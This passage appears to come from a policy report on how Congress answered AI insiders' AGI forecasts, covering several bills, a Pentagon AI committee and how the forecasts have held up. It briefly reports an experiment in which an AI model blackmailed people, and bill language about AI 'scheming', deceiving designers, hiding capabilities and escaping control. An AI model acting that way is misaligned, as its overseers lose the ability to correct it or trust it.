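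Hinson asked how Anthropic handled possible conflicts of interest, given some staff members' ties to the Biden administration and Open Philanthropy. Clark said the company's simple goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". Mowshowitz was disappointed that Clark didn't defend Anthropic's concern about catastrophe. "Relied on" is a mild way to describe keeping control of AI as capable as a country of geniuses, though Clark was giving a cautious answer to an unfriendly question.

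Clark's other answers are easier to defend. He raised the blackmail experiment himself before any member asked, and told the committee that winning the race would not be enough without safety. The experiment was artificial, and he said Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in the real world, so it would have been misleading to tell Dunn that his computer was about to turn on him. Mowshowitz did not identify any fact that Anthropic had concealed. The blackmail research and Amodei's warning about jobs were both public, so it is fairer to say that Clark understated the danger than that he hid it.

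Khanna also asked whether the law should require outside verification for some high-risk AI, even if the verifier only checked a company against its own standards. Clark thought it was too early, because experts first had to agree on the tests. Mowshowitz thought the law should require it. Clark's concern was reasonable, since compulsory tests that nobody trusts could give false reassurance. But checking a company against its own standards did not need new tests, and Clark did not say what was wrong with that option.

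Clark told Khanna that standard tests for national security risks should ideally be ready within a year, by about June 2026. On his timeline, Congress would then have six to nine months to decide whether to make the tests compulsory and pass a law before powerful AI arrived.

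## What Congress did in law

Congress's main response to AGI in law was to create a Pentagon committee. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered senior military officials to prepare for AI that might "approach or achieve" AGI, but it put no duties on the companies trying to build AGI. At the start of December 2026, the proposals closest to what insiders had requested, on licensing, testing and whistleblowers, were still outlines or bills. Any bill not passed before that Congress ended in early January 2027 would lapse.

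### Licensing proposals in 2023 and 2024

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework for an AI law in September 2023, less than two months after Amodei and Bengio had testified to them. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. People harmed by a model could sue its developer, which could not rely on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The senators also proposed disclosure duties, limits on exports of advanced AI to adversaries, and safeguards for consumers and children.

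Altman had wanted licensing to begin as the technology approached AGI. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have applied it to models already on sale. That rule would have been easier to enforce, because a regulator can compare a new model with GPT-4 far more easily than it can decide whether something is AGI. But the comparison would have become less useful once smaller firms could match GPT-4. The senators never turned the whole framework into a bill.

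In April 2024 four other senators proposed a narrower scheme for "extreme" risks. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. Their scheme addressed AI that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack, and would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to notify the government before training such a model and get a licence before releasing it. The senators left open whether a new agency or an existing department should run the system.

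This was close to the danger Amodei had described in 2023, and a senator could support it without accepting any forecast of AGI. The four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill based on it in December 2024. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to LegiPlex's database entry *US Congress Senate Bill SB2604* (2025). It lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired.

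### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. His co-sponsors were the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Hawley. All five had taken part in hearings with AI company insiders.

Existing law mainly protects people who report that someone has broken the law. The Senate text would also protect two kinds of report about lawful conduct. A worker could report a security lapse that might let someone, including a foreign government, steal advanced AI. A worker could also report that a company had failed to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Either report would be protected if the worker reasonably believed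 it, even if it turned out to be mistaken.

William Saunders's warning about OpenAI's weak security would easily fit the first category. The second would probably cover an engineer who reported that a company was about to release a dangerous model after too little testing. A general fear that AGI might arrive in three years probably would not qualify, because the danger has to be specific.

The bill covers employees and contractors, including former ones, who go to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager with the power to act. It does not cover people who go to the press. The Right to Warn letter had also called for protecting some public disclosures.

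Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The bill's burden of proof comes from a law that protects airline workers who report safety problems. The worker has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

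That rule could make a large difference, because motives are hard to prove. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Sayidali et al. argue that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

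No contract could waive the bill's protections. A company could still ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it, as OpenAI once did, but it could not use that promise to punish someone for making a protected report to a senator.

Employees' disclosures influenced the bill, although its text mentions neither AGI nor any witness. In announcing it, Senator Chuck Grassley's office cited his 2024 letter to Altman about OpenAI's restrictive agreements. This is the clearest documented link between insiders and a particular bill, and it came from evidence about contracts rather than a forecast.

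Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill already met most of the requirements for a strong law. But they warned that it might not protect outside evaluators hired to test models, or employees who report breaches of state AI law. The second gap matters because several states, but not Congress, have passed safety laws for the most advanced models.

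*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, in support of the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

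### The AGI Safety Act

Raja Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act was the measure most directly about AGI and the least detailed. The transcript published by the House Select Committee on China shows that he was still "working on" the bill when he announced it at a hearing in June 2025. It would require alignment and obedience to the law. Jack Clark and the other witnesses had not yet spoken, so their testimony that morning cannot have prompted the bill, though Krishnamoorthi had met Clark before.

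The AGI Safety Act is not among the bills on advanced AI safety that the law firm Crowell & Moring discussed in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (November 2026). Krishnamoorthi did not say in his short description of the act who would decide whether a system was AGI.

### The vote on state AI laws

The House's version of the 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate's version tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

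Blackburn proposed the amendment. She had briefly agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate supporter, on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. She then withdrew from the deal, saying that Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, defended state consumer protection laws. Cruz had argued that conflicting state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China, but he voted to remove the moratorium after his compromise collapsed.

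These reasons had little to do with when AGI would arrive. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican in the House, came closer to that question. She had voted for the budget bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and then opposed the provision as a violation of states' rights. She also said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Her argument was similar to the one Seth Moulton and Clark had made in June, but it relied on uncertainty instead of a forecast.

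The lopsided result exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. The moratorium was bound to lose by the time they voted, so senators who preferred a single federal standard had no reason to defend it. The idea returned within a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had included a shorter moratorium in a draft federal AI law.

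### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to Cruz's Commerce Committee. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, if asked, to hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). A developer that refused could not release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

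The department would offer classified tests, conducted partly by specialists with skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, independent assessors would also take part. The tests would measure the likelihood of several kinds of incident:

- loss of control over a system
- use of a system as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group
- threats to critical infrastructure
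- serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition or the labour market
- "scheming", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and update it at least once a year. The programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill provides no money for the programme.

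The ban applies only to companies that refuse to take part or to share information, so a developer could release a model that had done badly in the tests. Under the 2023 framework, a developer would have needed a licence. The later bill is easier to defend as a first step, because Amodei and Toner had both told Congress that the science of testing AI was immature, and a licensing body created in 2023 would therefore have had little reliable evidence to use. But if AGI is only two or three years away, Congress might not have time to spend a year collecting evidence and then negotiate a second law.

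The bill does not use the term AGI, but the Senate text opens by saying that testing is necessary as AI moves "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that could work alone for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people across most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. This is a lower bar than Toner's definition, because the system would only have to equal people at most tasks. It is closer to AGI with extra autonomy and the ability to modify itself.

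The bill would require the Energy Department to help Congress judge whether AI was likely to reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization". The bill would not authorise the government to take over a company, but two senators from different parties wanted officials to prepare that option.

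Some of the drafting is weak. The definition of loss of control includes any system that "deviates from rules" set by its designers or operators. A chatbot that swore at a customer against instructions would count, as would a system that sabotaged its own off-switch. Statistics that combined the two would be of little use to Congress. The computing threshold is also too rigid. The secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution before it took effect. That could make it hard to update the threshold, which Altman had advised doing in 2023.

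The bill cites no witness. Its classified tests for loss of control and weaponisation closely match a request Mark Beall made to the House Select Committee three months earlier, although the similarity does not prove that he inspired it.

Blackburn became a co-sponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that, as a Commerce subcommittee chair, she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition could still stop it. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. In a letter obtained by Solender (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026), they wrote that recent hacking by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. The sponsors were now citing past events, which are easier to defend than predictions. Their bill had not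 become law by December.

### The Pentagon committee on advanced AI

On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had helped run the Senate's private AI forums, proposed a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. On it, top defence officials would study how close AGI was, what adversaries were doing to achieve it, and how the Pentagon could use it or defend against it. The bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks".

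Congress included a revised version in the annual defence authorisation act, which sets military policy and almost always passes. DefenseScoop reported on the compromise text that December in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The provision became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's online copy, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

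The name changed to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, and the committee's remit widened to all AI more advanced than existing systems. The enacted version dropped Rounds's suggestion of loans and purchase commitments to help the Pentagon adopt AGI, and added risk mitigation and a study of how commanders could override AI. Negotiators kept AGI in the text but removed the definition, as Lawfare noted. Rounds's own bill had defined the term, and the 2024 roadmap he wrote with colleagues had asked congressional committees to do so.

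The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee. The law required the Pentagon to establish it by 1 April 2026 and hold at least one meeting every three months. Its first report is due by 31 January 2027. Clark's and Altman's forecasts were among the shortest Congress had heard. If Clark's date for powerful AI was right, the Pentagon could receive advice on preparing for it at about the time it arrived. The committee will close at the end of 2027, more than a year before the end of Trump's term, the deadline in Altman's forecast.

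Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, thought the committee could push the Pentagon to make plans it would otherwise neglect. They warned that it could become a "box-checking exercise", because Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget and it might meet only three or four times before reporting. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the law did not require an announcement. In March, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans.

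Other parts of the act, which do not depend on AGI, addressed concerns that insiders had raised. One section requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for its AI contractors. Another directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments, according to Lawfare. This partly answers Saunders and Toner, but guidance does not compel companies to improve their security.

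The Pentagon must also assess the main AI systems it uses by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used only for research or testing. Some of the department's most powerful AI could escape assessment because few people have access to it.

### The bills of 2026

Negotiations became more serious in September 2026, after the agent incidents and public warnings by current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was discussing a new law with Cruz and Klobuchar, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reproduced by Ya Libnan. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test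 their products. Negotiators also discussed a power to block the release of unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court. That would go further than Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

On 16 September John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to quickly pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to build an off-switch into advanced models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. That is a reasonable objection to a vague rule, though a narrow definition of "advanced" could address it. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence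 instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the House in July 2026. Companies training the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would require most of the disclosure and auditing that Toner requested in 2024.

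The proposal would also replace some state safety laws, which made it harder for some Democrats to accept. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws with weaker requirements, and was considering going ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Clark had discussed the possibility of such AI development with the House Select Committee in 2025.

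Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to stop development altogether. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition covers what most witnesses called AGI, the technology that OpenAI exists to build, though the bill does not use that term.

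Democrats won both chambers in the November election and will control committees from January 2027, but that does not guarantee a law. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and that most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules because the government already had enough authority.

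### The witnesses' requests and what Congress enacted

The table is current as of the start of December 2026. Some witnesses disagreed with these requests, and Altman had dropped his call for licensing by 2025.

| Request | Witnesses who made it | What Congress enacted | Main proposals not enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Toner, Saunders | No protection specific to AI | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
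| Third-party testing | Altman in 2023, Amodei, Bengio, Saunders | Assessments of the main AI systems the Pentagon uses, but no general duty on developers | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, FRONTIER Act |
| Transparency | Toner, Clark | No disclosure law for developers of the most capable models | FRONTIER Act |
| Oversight body | Altman in 2023, Marcus, Saunders | A Pentagon committee with no authority over developers | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, AI Safety Review Office |
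| Export controls | Clark, Beall | None of the chip export bills named below | Chip Security Act, AI OVERWATCH Act |

States required some transparency that Congress did not. Basumallik and colleagues note that California and New York have passed reporting requirements for the most advanced AI. California's law also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, including some that break no other law. These state laws met part of Toner's request, but employees in other states may have no equivalent protection. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have replaced parts of the state laws.

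Export controls had support in both parties, and witnesses as different as Clark and Thomas Mahnken favoured them, but policy partly moved the other way. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted computing power through data centres abroad, a loophole that Beall had asked Congress to close.

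John Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would require technology to verify the location of advanced chips and require companies to tell the government if they found that chips had gone to the wrong buyer. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. In November members were trying to add parts of both bills to the next defence authorisation act. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, supported including chip restrictions, which gave these proposals a better chance of becoming law before January than the bills on testing or licensing.

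## How the forecasts have fared

By early December 2026, only one of the main forecasts had passed its end date, and it wasn't about AGI. Dario Amodei had warned that AI might, by July 2026, supply everything an attacker lacked to make a biological weapon. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that the danger would arise if nobody put "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" in place, but he omitted this condition when he spoke.

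The wording in the table comes from written statements, except for Gary Marcus's and Yoshua Bengio's words and William Saunders's second forecast, which come from the hearings. Helen Toner's written statement, from May 2025, is CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*.

| Speaker | Claim | Hedge | Window | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2023 | AGI is "maybe let's say it's 50 years" away | Probably an illustration | About 2073 | Open |
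| Amodei, July 2023 | AI "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces" of a biological weapon | "Substantial risk", and only without guardrails | July 2025 to July 2026 | Closed |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI "within a few years, or decades" | Gave a long range | From about July 2028 at the worrying end, with no closing date | Open |
| Toner, September 2024 | Some insiders expect AGI "in as little as 1-3 years" | Others said 10 or 20 years; she did not know | September 2025 to September 2027 | Open, though the one-year estimates have expired |
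| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI "in as little as three years" | "Plausible"; "significant gaps to close" | September 2027 at the earliest | Not yet reached |
| Saunders, at the same hearing | "At least a 10% chance" of a system that could cause a catastrophe | "Probably going to be longer" | By about September 2027 | Open |
| Toner, May 2025, in the CSET text | Chief executives expect AGI "within the next 2-5 years" | "Likely"; possibly too optimistic | May 2027 to May 2030 | Not yet reached |
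| Altman, May 2025 | "Confident" of AGI during Trump's term | AGI is "a weakly defined term" | By January 2029 | Open |
| Clark, June 2025 | Powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | "Could" | Late 2026 to early 2027 | Just begun |

Most of these forecasts would be hard to prove wrong even after their dates had passed. Saunders only called AGI in three years plausible, so he would not be proved wrong if it failed to arrive by then. Toner was reporting what other people believed, so the accuracy of her statement doesn't depend on what happens by September 2027. Clark said "buildable" rather than "built", so if no such system exists next spring, he could still argue that a company with enough money and chips might have made one. Altman took the biggest risk of being proved wrong, because he was confident and gave a latest date, though his definition of AGI was loose.

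### The biological forecast

Amodei's extrapolation started from computing power. He told the subcommittee that multiplying three quantities roughly measured an AI system's power. Developers were increasing the number of chips used for a model two- to fivefold each year, the chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and training methods became about twice as efficient every year. The slowest of these rates multiply to nearly sixfold growth a year, or 32-fold over two years, and the fastest to 20-fold growth a year, or 8,000-fold over three.

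Either figure was a good reason to expect much better models. But Amodei gave senators no measurement of how much growth a model would need to go from filling in some steps "incompletely and unreliably" to filling in all of them, so his forecast of two to three years relied on judgment as well as arithmetic.

He also said that AI would supply the specialist knowledge that attackers lacked, and that this could "greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical ability to carry out a large attack. Later evidence has cast doubt on the link between these two claims.

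AI advanced faster in biological knowledge than most specialists expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, three months before Amodei's forecast window opened.

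Beginners can also use much of this knowledge, at least in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biosecurity-related biology problems. The AI group was about four times as accurate. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a finding that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially bought DNA.

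Accurate guidance helps an attacker only if the attacker can follow it, so Amodei's second claim needs a laboratory test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

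The process had three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). AI did help with some parts. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

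So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Given how many people actually succeeded without AI, they calculated only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence that the AI of summer 2025 didn't enable ordinary beginners to build a virus in two months, but poor evidence on whether AI doubled the small number who could.

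The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, and Amodei's window opened on 25 July, so the participants were using the earliest systems he could have meant. The trial matched his forecast in that the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, but it was easier than a real attack because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because newer biology tools make fewer errors and people are likely to get better at using them.

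Evidence from later in the window comes mostly from AI companies judging their own models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that older models, including Claude Opus 4, had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. In June 2025, Clark had described Opus 4 to Congress as Anthropic's most advanced model. So by the company's own later account, its best model fell short of Amodei's forecast when the window opened. Anthropic also said that its newer models could handle far more complex scientific tasks, and that it had tightened its rules on biology questions in response.

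The same Anthropic report described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. One was preparing a grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. The company banned the accounts. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company said it could not assert that the users had meant harm. The cases suggest that trained people wanted the models' help badly enough to hide what they were doing, but Amodei worried more about people without that training.

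Outsiders can't easily check these judgments, because each company writes its own standards and then decides whether its models meet them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revised thresholds for AI that could help develop novel biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic may have had good reasons to revise both as its tests improved, but the changes make it harder to tell whether a model's classification in 2026 means the same as one in 2025.

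A company can also draw a firmer conclusion than its experiment supports. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Some used Reflection's Beam model and others used Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, although it reported a small sample and one significant outlier. A small, noisy comparison between two models can't show that neither is dangerous, even if it fails to show that one is more dangerous than the other. No one tested the plans in a laboratory, although Reflection said it was in the early stages of such trials for more capable models.

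Amodei's forecast applied only if developers failed to put guardrails in place, and the record on that is mixed. Anthropic and others did add safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants in Zhang's experiment still reported little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an 11-month gap in Anthropic's own protections. The gap was less serious than the 133 million chats suggest, because contractors are a smaller group than the general public, but it is still a reason not to assume the guardrails were complete.

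Counting attacks would be a poor way to test these forecasts. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. Even at the higher figure, more than 98 years in 100 would have no such epidemic.

Amodei was therefore largely right that AI would soon supply specialist knowledge, and he saw this earlier than most of the experts in the survey. There is much less support for his view that this would let many more people carry out an attack, because the only large laboratory trial found little benefit and used models from the first weeks of his window. "Substantial risk" was a defensible phrase in 2023. If it is read as a prediction that amateurs would be making weapons by July 2026, there is no good evidence that it came true. In April 2026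 Toner was still saying that AI companies thought their systems "might soon" make amateur bioterrorism possible.

### The AGI forecasts

Whether Clark's forecast has come true depends heavily on which part of his definition is applied. If Anthropic's newer models handle far more complex scientific work, as the company claims, they are arguably already a major advance on the systems of June 2025, at least in biology. But a model could beat virologists at troubleshooting and still fall well short of the much higher standard of a "country of geniuses."

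In arguing for AGI, Saunders relied on a programming competition, and Altman on the shrinking time computers needed to beat people at each new test. By 2025 models did very well on biology tests, but in the laboratory trial they barely helped novices finish the real work. That is a reason to discount forecasts based mainly on test scores.

Hong and colleagues measured what beginners could do with AI, whereas AGI in OpenAI's sense would work on its own, so their result isn't decisive. In the trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. An AI agent wouldn't depend on someone who has never seen a cell culture to upload photographs or ask the right questions. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents outperformed the median human expert in a set of tests that included designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. Part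 of the gap between test performance and practical results may therefore close as people do less of the work themselves. Physical skill would remain a problem, as would any job where nobody can define success in advance.

Some forecast dates have moved later as time has passed. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) repeated in April 2026 that the chief executives expected AGI "within the next 2-5 years". She had used the same words in May 2025 and supported them with the same three quotations. Taken literally, the earliest date had moved from May 2027 to April 2028. One of the quotations no longer fitted, because Amodei had named 2026 or 2027, before the new range began.

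Toner said in a footnote that she had adapted the statement from her earlier one, so she probably carried the sentence over without meaning to report a delay. Even so, a legislator who hears "two to five years" at each hearing could reasonably conclude either that AGI keeps being delayed or that nobody is checking the forecasts.

Her definition had also changed. In 2024 she described AGI as roughly as smart as a human, but in 2025 and 2026 she described it as as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. The newer standard is harder to meet, since most people are not experts in even one field. AGI could therefore arrive on time under the first definition but years late under the second.

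Altman's smaller predictions are a weak test of his big one. His predictions for 2025 were about products OpenAI planned to release, so they tested the company's schedule more than its understanding of the technology. He hedged his predictions for 2026 and 2027 with "may" and "could", so a year without scientific breakthroughs or useful robots would not prove him wrong.

The most useful evidence for judging the short forecasts would be a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Toner explained in April 2026 that many researchers and chief executives think AI that improves AI could start a feedback loop, in which each generation of systems helps build a better one faster. Forecasts based on today's pace would then put AGI too late, but if no such loop began, the shortest estimates would lose one of the main arguments for them. Clark's figures on how much Claude could speed up the training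 of another model were an early attempt to measure this, but they covered only one task.

Toner asked Congress to make companies disclose how much they use AI internally and how far they have automated their research. She wrote that companies currently decide what to share about the pace of progress, when, and in what form. That makes it hard for senators to test a forecast of near-term AGI before its date arrives.

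Forecasts that AGI will take much longer are even harder to disprove in the near future. The absence of AGI by December 2026 could not confirm Marcus's forecast of 50 years, though the arrival of AGI would refute it at once. Greg Brockman's 2016 forecast of 10 to 100 years is similarly hard to disprove, because its range opened at the end of 2026, as Clark's did, and has 90 years left to run.

### What an insider's forecast is worth

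Amodei had early access to his company's models, and before he testified the company had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to find out what they could do. This gave him a better basis than most outsiders had for predicting how quickly AI would acquire specialist knowledge, and he predicted it more accurately than most of the experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed.

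Insiders can know a model well without knowing how well people will do with it in a laboratory, an office or a hospital, and outside experts can misjudge that too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but 5.2% did. The virologists' median was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%.

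Whether the general forecasters beat the specialists depends on which prediction one scores. The virologists also expected 30% of the group without AI to succeed, so they predicted that AI would raise the success rate by about a third. The superforecasters expected 8% without AI, so they predicted that AI would double it. The virologists were further off about how many beginners would succeed, but arguably closer about how much AI would help. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

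Outside experts made opposite mistakes in the two surveys. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a test, and they expected it to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did. Adding five years to every expert forecast would have reduced the second error but made the first one worse. It makes more sense to ask whether a witness is forecasting a model's performance on a test or its effects outside the test.

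Insiders' forecasts deserve less weight because of selection effects and self-interest. People who think AGI is far off rarely join a company to build it, and an executive's warning can benefit the company.

The forecasts are also far from independent, so agreement among them counts for less. Amodei, Clark, Altman, Saunders and Toner had all worked at OpenAI or sat on its board. Amodei told senators that at OpenAI in 2018 he had been one of the first researchers to document that AI improves smoothly with more computing power. Altman and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan based their expectations on the same pattern. If that pattern breaks down before AGI arrives, most of these forecasts will fail together. Bengio is the main exception in the table, since he never worked for OpenAI, but he was reacting to the same generation of systems.

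A track record could help show which insiders deserve trust, but it builds very slowly from low-probability warnings. Saunders gave at least a 10% chance that a system capable of causing a catastrophe would exist by about September 2027. Suppose he had said exactly 10% and a sceptic had said 1%. If no such system appears by then, Saunders will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 99%, a ratio of only 1.1 to one in the sceptic's favour. A senator who began by trusting them equally should then put the chance that the sceptic had the better forecast at about 52%.

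If such a system does appear, Saunders will have given it a probability of 0.10 and the sceptic 0.01. That favours Saunders by ten to one, and the senator should become about 91% confident in him. It would take around 24 separate warnings of this kind that did not come true to count against Saunders as strongly as one success would count for him. Congress heard only a handful of forecasts, and several depended on the same assumption.

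Firm forecasts are easier to learn from. Suppose that by "confident" Altman meant an 80% chance of AGI before January 2029, and that a doubter gave it 20%. If the date passes without AGI, the doubter will have given that outcome an 80% chance and Altman 20%, which favours the doubter by four to one. Altman never gave a number, so the 80% is a guess. Clark's "could" is even harder to convert into a probability, because it would fit a 5% chance as well as a 60% one.

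## Whether the testimony moved security-minded legislators

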